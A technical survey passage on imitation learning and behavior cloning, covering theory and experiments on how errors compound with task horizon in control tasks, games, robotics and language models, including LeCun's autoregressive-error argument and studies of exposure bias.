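The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. The shortfall now shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

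When reward accrues at each step, this slower rate makes the number of demonstrations needed grow with the square of the horizon again. Suppose the expert's first move is a coin flip between a route worth $H$ and a route worth nothing. A student that takes the good route 45% of the time loses $0.05H$ on average. To lose no more than one step's reward, it has to match the expert's probability to within $1/H$, which takes on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations, or about 10,000 at a horizon of 100. Querying the expert doesn't help, since each query returns only one more flip. Foster and colleagues prove that no online method avoids this rate in the worst case. Growth is linear again if no single action, good or bad, changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

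Pass/fail tasks avoid this problem because $\sigma^2$ is no larger than the variance of the expert's total reward. If the expert passes a share $p$ of its runs, that variance is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25 at any horizon. It is zero for an expert that always passes, even if its runs take different routes. Developers who keep only the runs that passed their tests get closer to this case, but the guarantee then covers only the kinds of task that the expert solved.

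### What "horizon-independent" leaves out

The horizon-independent result counts demonstrations. It doesn't imply that a given student does equally well at every length. Suppose that a trained student differs from its expert by a squared Hellinger distance of $d$ at every step, whatever the state. Over a run of $H$ steps, the distance is

$$D^2 = 2 - 2\left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)^H$$

With $d = 0.001$, $D^2$ is about 0.01 at 10 steps, 0.1 at 100 and 0.79 at 1,000. After about 270 steps, the bound $4R \cdot D^2$ exceeds $R$ and so guarantees nothing. If the quality per step stays fixed, the student drifts further from the expert as the task gets longer, much as the classic picture suggests.

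The theorem is compatible with this because longer demonstrations contain more data. A hundred runs of 1,000 steps contain ten times as many decisions as a hundred runs of 100 steps, and they all train the same weights. If the student can represent the expert, the extra data reduces $d$ by about a factor of ten, so the distance over the whole run stays about the same. The developer has to train on more tokens, and someone has to produce the longer demonstrations.

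The guarantee is also only relative to the expert. If the expert passes 40% of long tasks, a nearly perfect clone passes about 40% too. Longer tasks may need a more complicated policy, which enlarges $\Pi$, as Foster and colleagues found when they trained small language models to close brackets in the right order. And the demonstrations have to come from the tasks the student will face, at their full length. If the training trajectories are cut off at a token budget, as they were for the terminal agents that Dang and colleagues trained, the guarantee doesn't cover the part of the task the student never saw.

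### Students that cannot represent the expert

All of these bounds assume a realizable problem. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine what happens without that assumption. They ask how much worse the trained student can be than the best one in $\Pi$, and define an amplification factor $C$ by

$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*) + (\text{a term that vanishes as } N \text{ grows})$$

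For log loss, $C$ grows in proportion to the horizon. If the best available student is nearly perfect, at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, the trained student's squared distance can still be of order 0.01 when $H = 100$. At $H = 10{,}000$, it can be about as large as possible.

The cause is that log loss heavily penalizes rare but severe failures. Suppose training must choose between two students of a deterministic expert. Student A copies the expert exactly on 99.9% of tasks, but on the remaining 0.1% it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 0.1. Student B reproduces the expert's whole run about 37% of the time on every task. Student B's average log loss is 1 per run. Student A's is zero on most tasks and $2.3H$ on the rest, for an average of $0.0023H$. Minimizing log loss therefore favors A for tasks shorter than about 430 steps and B for longer ones, even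 though B matches the expert on only 37% of runs and A would match it on 99.9%.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that $C$ is at most about $H \log W$, apart from a factor that depends on how reliably the result must hold. $W$ is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to the student's, which is 10 for student A. If a student can give zero probability to something the expert does, $W$ is infinite and log loss can fail completely. Counting by turn instead of by token doesn't help much, because it makes $H$ smaller but a turn of 400 tokens can have a log ratio 400 times that of a single token.

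A developer who knows the probabilities the expert gave to its own actions can mix a little of them into the student's before taking the logarithm, which keeps any single step from producing an enormous loss. Training several students on separate parts of the data and then choosing among them makes a bad outcome less likely. These repairs are easy, but they still leave a factor of about $H$.

A statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator removes even that amplification. It compares candidate students on whole runs and limits how much any one run can count, so student A's rare disasters would no longer outweigh the other 99.9% of its runs. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to avoid amplification. But the method must compare each candidate with every other candidate, and Rohatgi and colleagues consider it impractical compared with ordinary training. They also prove,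 under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can shrink the factor to nearly constant, even for a simple class of models with fixed features.

Their best-known result is that any method that adds up a loss over separate steps, and some methods that consult the expert online, must incur a factor of order $H$ on some task. But the construction gives each step its own policy, and the best student's distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$. Even multiplied by $H$, this is negligible at the lengths that matter for agents. The result rules out a general proof that step-by-step training is safe, but it is weak evidence that the extra factor does much harm to a real language model. The $H \log W$ result for log loss is more worrying because it allows for mismatches of ordinary size.

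Whether the extra horizon factor appears also depends on how the mismatch is measured. Foster and colleagues get a horizon-free guarantee for log loss even under misspecification if they measure the mismatch with the chi-squared divergence, which is harsher than the Hellinger distance. The chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes a student that assigns extremely low probability to the expert's runs, so it can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small. Student A has a small Hellinger distance from its expert and an enormous chi-squared divergence, so the guarantee holds for it but is too loose to be useful.

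### Evidence that misspecification drives the growth

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts with full access to the simulator's state to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The students saw only the last three observations, so they could not always tell which state they were in. Tasks ranged from 50 to 450 steps, with rewards scaled so that longer runs weren't worth more. The behavior-cloned students' shortfall relative to the experts grew strongly with task length, while that of students trained with DAgger grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where the student had the same network and information as its expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more basic cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of data. Comparing the two sets of experiments supports this conclusion but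 doesn't prove it, because they were run separately.

Their theory also shows when hidden information does lasting damage. Suppose that each observation misleads the student with probability $\delta$. If the environment is deterministic, later observations correct earlier ones, and an ideal student that uses its whole history loses an amount of order $\delta$ at any horizon $H$. If the environment randomizes its state at every step, the history is useless, and the distance between the student's runs and the expert's is at least of order $\delta H$, up to a fixed maximum. In such an environment with $\delta = 0.01$, the student's runs may have little in common with the expert's after about a hundred steps.

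### Imperfect experts

Misspecification can't explain every failure of cloning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that on-policy distillation often beats supervised fine-tuning even when teacher and student share an architecture, and the student should therefore be able to represent the teacher. They propose that the teacher is noisy. At each step, it follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ and does something else with probability $\eta$. The developer wants the student to match the good policy.

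The number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings alone then grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, and Sriraman and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. With 1% noise, the factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. This factor is roughly the number of recordings needed to find one with no corrupted actions. If the student can query the same noisy teacher about the states it reaches, the number of interactions it needs grows at most with the square of the horizon.

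This doesn't contradict the theorem of Foster and colleagues, whose student has to match the expert as recorded, mistakes included. If an expert types a wrong command once in a hundred turns and then corrects it, a perfect clone does both. Sriraman and colleagues set a higher goal, and their worst case assumes that a corrupted run contains no useful information about what the good policy would have done. Coding demonstrations that passed their tests are much more informative than that, since the expert must have repaired any serious mistake.

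Their experiments fit both explanations for the weakness of cloning. In a synthetic task, small transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out the intermediate steps. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest. When each token had a 20% chance of being corrupted, and every token after a corrupted one was also corrupt, cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions, while their own variants reached perfect accuracy. They then trained a 270-million-parameter model to copy a larger one, with 1 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. All the online methods beat cloning substantially, even without added noise. The noisy teacher in this test got no answers right, so the result under noise shows what can happen in an extreme case, not what to expect from ordinary teachers.

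Other recent work looks for weaker requirements than realizability. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a result by Viano and colleagues in which efficient imitation is possible even when the student can't represent the expert's policy, as long as it can represent how valuable each action would be if the expert took over afterwards.

### How the assumptions fit language models

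Shared weights are the easiest condition to check, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The case that led to Rajaraman and colleagues' $H^2$ therefore doesn't arise. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, usually computed only on the expert's own tokens and not on tool outputs. Leaving out tool outputs agrees with the theory, since the environment's part of the likelihood doesn't depend on the policy. Pass/fail scoring caps the total reward at 1.

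Language models also avoid a problem that robots face, because tokens are discrete. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) analyzes a case with continuous actions, such as motor commands, in which error can grow as fast as $2^H$. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that rounding actions to discrete values keeps the growth polynomial if the system is stable and the policy is smooth.

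The student's size is harder to fit into the theory. For linear models with $d$ parameters, Foster and colleagues' distance falls roughly as $d/N$. The student in the yamllint run had 32 billion parameters and learned from 2,000 trajectories, so a bound of this form would guarantee nothing. Pretraining presumably makes up for the shortage of data, because a pretrained model needs only a small adjustment to act like an agent, but these theorems don't describe that effect. They are therefore a good guide to how the error changes with length, but not to how large it is.

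The theory also requires very precise training. Foster and colleagues' guarantee allows for imperfect optimization, but it adds up the excess loss over a whole run. The average code trajectory in the *TrajLong* dataset has about 18,600 tokens for the student to predict. If the student's loss is 0.0001 per token higher than the best achievable, the excess over the run is about 1.9, and a guarantee about pass/fail success is uninformative once the excess reaches 1. A per-token excess that small would be nearly invisible on a training curve.

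Realizability is the most doubtful assumption. Rohatgi and colleagues give distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student as a standard example of misspecification, and most of the students described so far copied a stronger model. The factor of $H$ can return under misspecification, but it multiplies the distance between the expert and the best available student, which should shrink as the student gets larger. A bigger student given the same demonstrations could therefore handle longer tasks, so the limit on task length would not be fixed.

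Hidden reasoning is a separate difficulty. A model may think for thousands of tokens before issuing a command, and the recordings may contain only the command. But an expert's private reasoning affects the repository only through its commands, whereas Song and colleagues' students could not see facts about the world that affected their reward. A student that issued the same commands with the same probabilities, given the same visible history, would pass just as often, so in principle the recordings contain everything essential.

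In practice, the student would have to produce the right command from the history immediately, while the expert used thousands of steps of computation. Even a student as large as the expert may be unable to represent that mapping. Letting the student reason before it acts restores the missing computation, but if the recordings contain only commands, the student has no expert reasoning to copy.

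## Experiments in games, simulated control and robotics

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on four simulated tasks of adjustable length. For each task, they recorded a set number of runs by a neural network expert at a given length, then trained a student with the same architecture from random starting weights, using log loss. They measured how far the student's average reward fell short of the expert's and repeated the process at other lengths. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every length, a case where the theory predicts that the gap won't grow with length.

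Two of the tasks stay equally hard as they get longer. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for moving to the right without falling. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player sees only the screen and shoots enemies. As runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the student's shortfall stayed roughly flat in Walker2d and shrank in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suspect that the shortfall shrank because longer runs provide more data.

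In the third task, a car moves up a grid one row at a time and can change lanes to avoid obstacles. A collision puts it in a state it can never leave, and it earns reward only by reaching the goal. As in the ditch example, the car cannot recover, but the shortfall rose only slightly with length.

It rose clearly in the fourth task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. A longer string requires the model to track more open brackets, so the expert has to be more complex. As a rough measure of complexity, Foster and colleagues multiplied together the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. This product grew much more with length in the bracket task than in the car task, which fits the two results, though two tasks are limited evidence.

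They also checked whether the loss on recorded data predicts how well a student performs when it acts on its own. In Walker2d, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, the student's reward rose as its log loss on held-out expert runs fell. When they trained with squared error instead, students with nearly the same held-out loss sometimes earned quite different rewards.

Each student has its expert's architecture, so the experiments assume realizability, meaning that the student could in principle copy its expert exactly. They can't test this assumption, which is the one that matters most for language-model agents. They don't cover a small model copying a larger one, or a student that sees less than its expert, the case in which Song and colleagues found strong growth. Each student also trained on runs of the same length as those it was tested on. A 500-step walk is much like ten 50-step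 walks, whereas a long software task is rarely a short one repeated. The results do show that length alone, up to 500 steps, need not hurt a student when realizability holds.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The classic bound counts how often the student disagrees with the expert. A motor command is a real number, so a student that applies a force of 0.731 where the expert applied 0.730 counts as disagreeing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this makes the count useless. Given $n$ examples of a smooth function, a learner can predict its values to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case it will almost never predict one exactly. A student with continuous actions is therefore slightly wrong at nearly every step, and its performance depends on whether these small errors shrink or grow.

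A system is *exponentially stable* if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can go badly wrong even when the system is exponentially stable both on its own and under the expert's control. They construct a family of such problems. For any method that learns only from recorded expert runs, the family contains a problem where the student's error when it controls the system exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows like $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. The result covers students whose actions vary smoothly with the current state and have either no randomness or the same randomness in every state.

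The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and two controls, $u$ and $v$. With the free parameter of the construction set to 0.4, the first system moves according to

$$x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

and the second according to

$$x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = 0.2y + v$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the values at the next step. With both controls at zero, both systems settle back to zero. In the first one, $x$ would grow if nothing else acted on it, but a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back.

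The demonstrations all start at $x = 0$, where both experts set $u = -0.6y$. This cancels the influence of $y$ and keeps $x$ at exactly zero. If $x$ moved away from zero, the first expert would add $-1.4x$ to its control and the second would add $0.9x$, but this difference never appears in the demonstrations.

A student that copies the experts at $x = 0$ also cancels the influence of $y$, which had kept the first system stable. How a small error in $x$ grows or shrinks then depends on the student's own correction, which can be written as $ax$ near the path. Each step multiplies the error by $1.4 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.9$ in the second. The error shrinks in the first system only if $a$ is between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and in the second only if $a$ is between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no value works for both. The student can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. With the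 best compromise, $a = -0.25$, the error grows by 15% per step in either system, so an initial error of 0.001 passes 1 after about 50 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues then trained students on a system of this type. Throughout training, the students' loss on held-out expert data fell but their errors in operation rose, the opposite of what Foster and colleagues saw in Walker2d. Over a long enough run, random commands did better than every learned policy because the system's own stability kept the errors from building up.

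If the system is unstable when left alone, the worst case is more severe, because the error can double at every step. No student design avoids this, even one with memory. But these are worst cases, and the flat curve in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, is evidence that errors can compound much less in a typical control task.

### Action chunking

Many robot policies predict several actions from one look at the state and carry them out before looking again, a practice called *action chunking*. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this helps because the learned policy's feedback amplifies its errors, although engineers usually distrust control without feedback.

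In the two systems above, playing 20 actions in a row without reacting to $x$ lets the influence of $y$ reduce the student's deviation. An initial error in $x$ shrinks to about 18% of its size in the first system and 12% in the second. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. If the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the student's total error is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The proof assumes that the student's plans would be stable in the model of the system they imply, but that model doesn't have to be accurate.

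One experiment trained policies on a simulated robot tool-hanging task, using 100 expert runs with full state information. It varied how many actions the policy predicted and how many it carried out before observing the state again. Carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while predicting more actions without carrying them out made only a small, temporary difference. This counts against the idea that chunking helps mainly because longer predictions teach the network better features.

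Chunking failed badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, because a running body isn't stable without feedback. Robot arms are usually better suited to chunking because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy commands, which makes the system the policy controls stable.

### Noise in the demonstrations

When the system isn't stable, changing the student isn't enough, and the demonstrations have to change too. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple method in which the developer adds random noise to the expert's commands as the machine carries them out, but records the commands the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine off its path, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. In the pair of systems above, a single noisy run would show whether the expert adds $-1.4x$ or $0.9x$.

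When half the runs are noisy and half are clean, the student's error provably grows at most in proportion to the horizon, provided that the system and the policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable. The noise doesn't have to explore every direction, because the student's errors enter the system through the same controls as the noise. The directions in which errors grow fastest are therefore also those in which the noise pushes the system furthest.

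In HalfCheetah, cloning with noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, even though all its data was collected once, without running the student during training. In a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which can suffer when early students perform poorly. Performance collapsed, however, when the training data contained the noisy commands instead of the intended ones.

This is still behavior cloning as defined here, because the expert visits every state and supplies every label. It deliberately creates the conditions of Spencer and colleagues' "Goldilocks" regime, in which the expert sometimes drifts and corrects itself.

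### Why the exponential result doesn't carry over to tokens

Language-model agents choose from a finite set of tokens, so they can match the expert exactly, and the classic quadratic bound applies to them. Simchowitz and colleagues draw this contrast.

Their theorem for stable systems also doesn't cover students like language models, whose randomness depends on context and which read the whole task history before each action. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, Simchowitz and colleagues show that a policy with memory can compare the state before and after its first action, work out which system it is in, and correct its course from then on. An agent can similarly use the output of a failed command to choose its next one.

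Tokens offer less protection against compounding errors when they represent physical quantities. If a model writes a steering angle as text, rounding adds a small error at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that rounding errors can also compound exponentially when the favorable conditions that Cao and Xie assumed don't hold.

The lesson about missing information also applies to tokens. But a pretrained language model may have learned from other text how to recover from errors, while the students in these experiments had no such source to learn from.

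### A cloned Minecraft player

Most of these experiments used small networks and no more than a few hundred steps. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI project, used behavior cloning on a much larger scale. It trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things, using a simulated mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, or 72,000 actions per hour.

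Online Minecraft videos don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software logged their actions, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers each action from the frames before and after it. The model identified key presses correctly 90.6% of the time. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a network with 500 million parameters to predict each action from past frames alone. They trained some versions further with cloning on narrower data, reinforcement learning, or both. The reinforcement learning used a smaller network, ten-minute games and a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

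| Training | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| Cloning on web video | crafting tables, 0.19 per hour of play |
| Cloning on web video, then on early-game videos | 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but no new skills |
| Cloning on web video, then on contractors building houses | stone tools |
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | never learned to gather logs reliably |
| Cloning on web video, then reinforcement learning | iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
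| Cloning on web video and early-game videos, then reinforcement learning | a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

A skilled player needs about 970 actions to make a crafting table, 2,790 to make stone tools and usually more than 24,000 to make a diamond pickaxe. With cloning alone, the agent learned skills that take thousands of correct actions, and it also learned to swim, hunt and search villages. But it made crafting tables at about a thirtieth of the contractors' average rate of 5.44 an hour.

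Compounding error may explain part of this gap, but the agent also had no goal. It copied players who wanted different things, and nobody could instruct it to make a table. The house-building data supports this second explanation. Those extra demonstrations came from people with much the same aim, and they increased the agent's total crafting 59-fold even though it got no practice of its own.

More data also kept helping. Smaller models trained on subsets of the videos made crafting tables only with more than 5,000 hours of data. After further cloning on the house-building data, only the agent trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. Before that second round of cloning, the agent's play stopped improving a third of the way through its training on web video, but longer training on the video still led to better play after the second round. Nothing in these results suggests that cloning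 had reached a ceiling at this scale.

The loss on recorded actions was a poor measure of how well the agent played. After seven passes through the web videos, the agent's loss on the contractors' recordings began to rise, but its play didn't get worse. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently from the people in the videos, or that their recordings may have looked different.

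Reinforcement learning took the agent much further along the sequence of items. The best version made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal and the same ten minutes. Humans made a diamond pickaxe more often, in 12% of games against the agent's 2.5%. One would not expect copying alone to produce an agent that beats people on two of the three items. The reinforcement learning used about 14 billion frames, or roughly 200,000 hours of play, nearly three times the length of the videos used for cloning.

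Without cloning, however, the agent would have achieved almost nothing. Gathering one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing a tree, so an agent that starts from random actions almost never gets its first reward. The later stages depended on cloning as well. The version without early-game training stalled at smelting, probably because the cloned model almost never smelted iron even when it had the materials, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what an agent sometimes does. Baker and colleagues also had to penalize the agent for moving too far from the cloned policy. Without this penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, apparently because the agent forgot skills before they led to rewards.

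### Robots that practise

Robot developers have since combined the same elements in large pretrained models. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. In *π*0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence describes RECAP, a method for improving such a model with experience on real robots.

Developers first let the robot attempt a task, with a person stepping in to correct it. A second network then learns to estimate how well each attempt was going, and these estimates are used to label each action as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on the actions and their labels, so that developers can later prompt it for the better actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, explains why developers collect data in rounds instead of updating the model as the robot moves. The usual online methods need a lot of experience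 and can be unstable when training models of this size. Working in rounds also lets developers check on the physical robot whether each update helped.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate. The tasks included folding laundry in real homes, assembling boxes and making espresso. If the failures come from rare fatal mistakes equally likely at every step, halving the failure rate means the robot could handle a task twice as long with the same chance of success.

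These gains can't be credited to correcting covariate shift alone. The human corrections resemble DAgger, but the training also used rewards and the robot's own successes and failures. The starting model had already been trained with some reinforcement learning on recorded data, so it wasn't a pure clone. Part of the increase in completed work may come from faster work, because a clone tends to copy the pace and hesitations of its demonstrators.

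## Experiments on whether language models recover from their own errors

The robots and game players above learned from recordings of a single kind of task. A language model trains on a large share of the web, which may show it how to recover from mistakes as well as how to avoid them. Researchers have argued for years about whether this training is enough to stop small mistakes in generated text from growing into large ones.

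### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, made the best-known case that it is not. His target was *autoregressive* models, which generate each token from the tokens before it. In a thread that the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he called them "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". Let $e$ be the probability that a generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

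$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time and an answer of 5,000 tokens about 0.7%. LeCun accepted that training can reduce $e$, but thought that only a model that generates text differently could remove the problem. He repeated the argument at a New York University seminar, where he proposed his own architecture as the alternative, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

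The formula is the same as for a student that fails if it makes any mistake, with each token counted as a step. The blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the mathematics and lists three premises behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

LeCun has acknowledged that the second premise is an assumption. He added "assuming independence of errors" in a talk at the AI Action Summit, according to MCnad's *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*. He also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Fridman asked whether the training data might make the process self-correcting, which challenges the third premise.

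The formula holds even if errors are not independent, as long as the chance of a first error, given that everything before it was right, stays at $e$ throughout every answer. Errors that cluster in certain questions break this condition. Suppose a model never errs on half of all questions and errs at a rate of 0.002 per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 0.001, but it answers 57% of questions correctly at 1,000 tokens and 50% at 5,000, because it always gets the easy half right.

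The error rate can also fall within an answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, while the rest became more predictable as the text grew. If only $k$ of the $n$ tokens can ruin an answer, the chance of success is $(1-e)^k$. With $e = 0.01$ for these tokens and $k = 50$ in an answer of 1,000 tokens, that chance is about 61%. At 5,000 tokens, it drops to 8% if $k$ grows in proportion to length and to about 33% if $k$ grows with the square root of length, but stays at 61% if $k$ stops growing. Avoiding exponential decay therefore requires the number of risky tokens to grow more slowly than the text, not just to be a small share of it.

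Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that wrong answers tend to differ from one attempt to the next, so a majority vote over several attempts recovers much of the lost accuracy. This helps a developer who can run many attempts at a question with a short answer, but it is less useful to an agent halfway through changing a codebase.

A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* questioned the inference that unusual text is wrong. A sequence becomes less probable under a slightly different model as it gets longer, simply because it has more tokens. Likewise, the Hellinger distance in the theory above approached its maximum on long runs. But a user rarely needs one exact sequence. For example, a program with different variable names can pass the same tests.

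A language model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that the previous line was wrong and start again. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes an early local error as one that the model cannot roll back, which is true only of the token itself. If the tree of correct answers includes every text that could still end correctly, almost no single token takes the model outside it. Experiments are needed to measure how often models actually recover from their errors.

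### Exposure bias

Before LeCun made his argument, researchers in text generation studied this question under the name *exposure bias*. A language model is trained to predict the next token of text that a person wrote, but during generation it continues its own text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that the standard training method, teacher forcing, is behavior cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

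He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own text were leading it astray, replacing that text with human writing should make its continuation much better. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of a 101-million-word Wikipedia dataset, purely by next-word prediction, so it was imitation-only. Each test began with 20 words from a real article. The next 20 to 60 words came either from the article or from the model, and the model then wrote 20 more. They compared the two cases with a ratio:

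$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{quality of the continuation after human text}}{\text{quality of the continuation after the model's own text}}$$

Five automatic measures of quality and diversity gave ratios of about 1.01 or less. The ratio didn't rise meaningfully as the model's own text grew from 20 to 60 words, and tests at 80 and 100 words gave similar results.

Human judgments were similar. Paid raters scored continuations from 0 to 5 without first seeing the preceding text. The average was 3.61 after 60 words of human text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's text. The raters also scored how well each continuation fitted the preceding text, and here the gap was 0.11 to 0.13 points at every length. Some of that gap may reflect the quality of the preceding text, which the raters had to read to judge the fit.

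In a further test, He et al. came close to measuring the quantity in the classic theory. They treated their 16-layer model as the expert and trained a 4-layer student on text sampled from it. They then computed how far the student's next-word probabilities were from the expert's, both on the expert's text and on the student's. This gives the ratio of $\epsilon'$, the student's error on its own states, to $\epsilon$, its error on the expert's states, with error measured as a distance between probabilities instead of a count of disagreements. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not grow with length.

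This student was badly misspecified, so the result is surprising if misspecification makes errors grow. But a ratio can hide a problem in a weak student, because a student that starts out very uncertain has less room to get worse. The 4-layer model was already far from its expert on the expert's own text, with a *perplexity* of 84 against 24 on real articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so a value of 84 is like guessing among 84 equally likely words.

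He and colleagues also replaced 30% of the words in the text with random ones, and the quality of the model's continuation fell by about 10%. When they shuffled the words instead, the loss in quality shrank as the model wrote more before being scored. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it might be what prevents errors from accumulating.

### Evidence that errors accumulate

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters), which was also trained only by imitation, and used a GPT-2 model with further training on Wikipedia to stand in for the expert. The smaller model continued 20,000 passages from their first 50 tokens, up to a length of 512. At each token, they computed how much less probability the model gave to the expert's likely choices than the expert did, and summed this over the text the model had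 written. If errors did not compound, the total would be the per-step error times the length. They report how far the total exceeds this amount, and the excess depends heavily on how the model picks its next token.

| Way of choosing the next token | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token (greedy) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Search for the most probable sequence (beam) | 70% | 0.81 |
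| Random, using the model's own probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Random, with the probabilities flattened | 25% | 0.16 |
| Random among the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Random among the tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Human text | none | 0.03 |

They describe the total error as growing near-quadratically with length, but the measured growth is much milder than the worst case in the classic theory. At 512 tokens, the classic bound would allow a total of 512 times the floor, while the measured totals were between 1.25 and 1.7 times the floor. The percentage by which the total exceeded the floor grew roughly linearly with length, so the total behaves like $\epsilon(l + cl^2)$ at length $l$, with $c$ around 0.001, which keeps the quadratic part small at these lengths. It is unknown whether the linear trend would continue to 10,000 tokens.

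Text length explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. If the excess for ordinary random sampling grew steadily to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be about 5% at 60 tokens, the longest text for which He and colleagues reported full results. That is somewhat larger than the 1% to 3% they found, but a trend this shallow would have been hard to detect over a range of 40 words.

The two groups also chose tokens differently. He and colleagues sampled from the model's full probabilities, which training with log loss aims to match to the expert's. Greedy choice produces text that the expert would rarely write, even if the student's probabilities are perfect. Some of the 61% therefore comes from the method of choosing tokens and would remain even if the imitation were flawless.

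Model size is a weaker explanation, since both studies used small models and He and colleagues found little drift even in their 4-layer student. Familiarity with the material may matter more. He and colleagues' main model was trained on Wikipedia and produced text about Wikipedia topics, whereas GPT-2 was trained on general web text. Arora and colleagues used a language model as the expert, and its probabilities are a doubtful standard for judging badly degraded text. Both studies tested short prose from models far weaker than today's, and neither checked whether the text was true or completed a task.

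Arora and colleagues found that log perplexity on human text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the model's per-step error but only 0.40 with its average error on its own text. Low loss on recorded text is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on its own. The same applies to agents, including the Minecraft agent.

### How repetition loops form

The clearest case of a model going wrong as it continues its own text is a *repetition loop*. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 continued a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War. With greedy decoding, it wrote that the British and the Americans broke the blockade on 23 December, then repeated that sentence until the sample ended.

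Imitation can produce this repetition even if nothing went wrong in training. In human writing, a sentence that has just appeared three times in a row is probably part of a refrain, a form or a list, so a fourth copy is a good guess. Each copy then makes the next one more probable. The model's own output has created a context that no person would have written, but in which repeating is the correct prediction. The repeated file views in the yamllint run may have a similar cause.

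Random sampling reduces loops because it occasionally picks a less probable token, which breaks the repetition in the context. Arora and colleagues suggest that interrupting loops early keeps the text close to the model's training data. More random sampling also carries a risk for agents, since an unlikely token in a shell command can do damage.

### Planting mistakes in a model's reasoning

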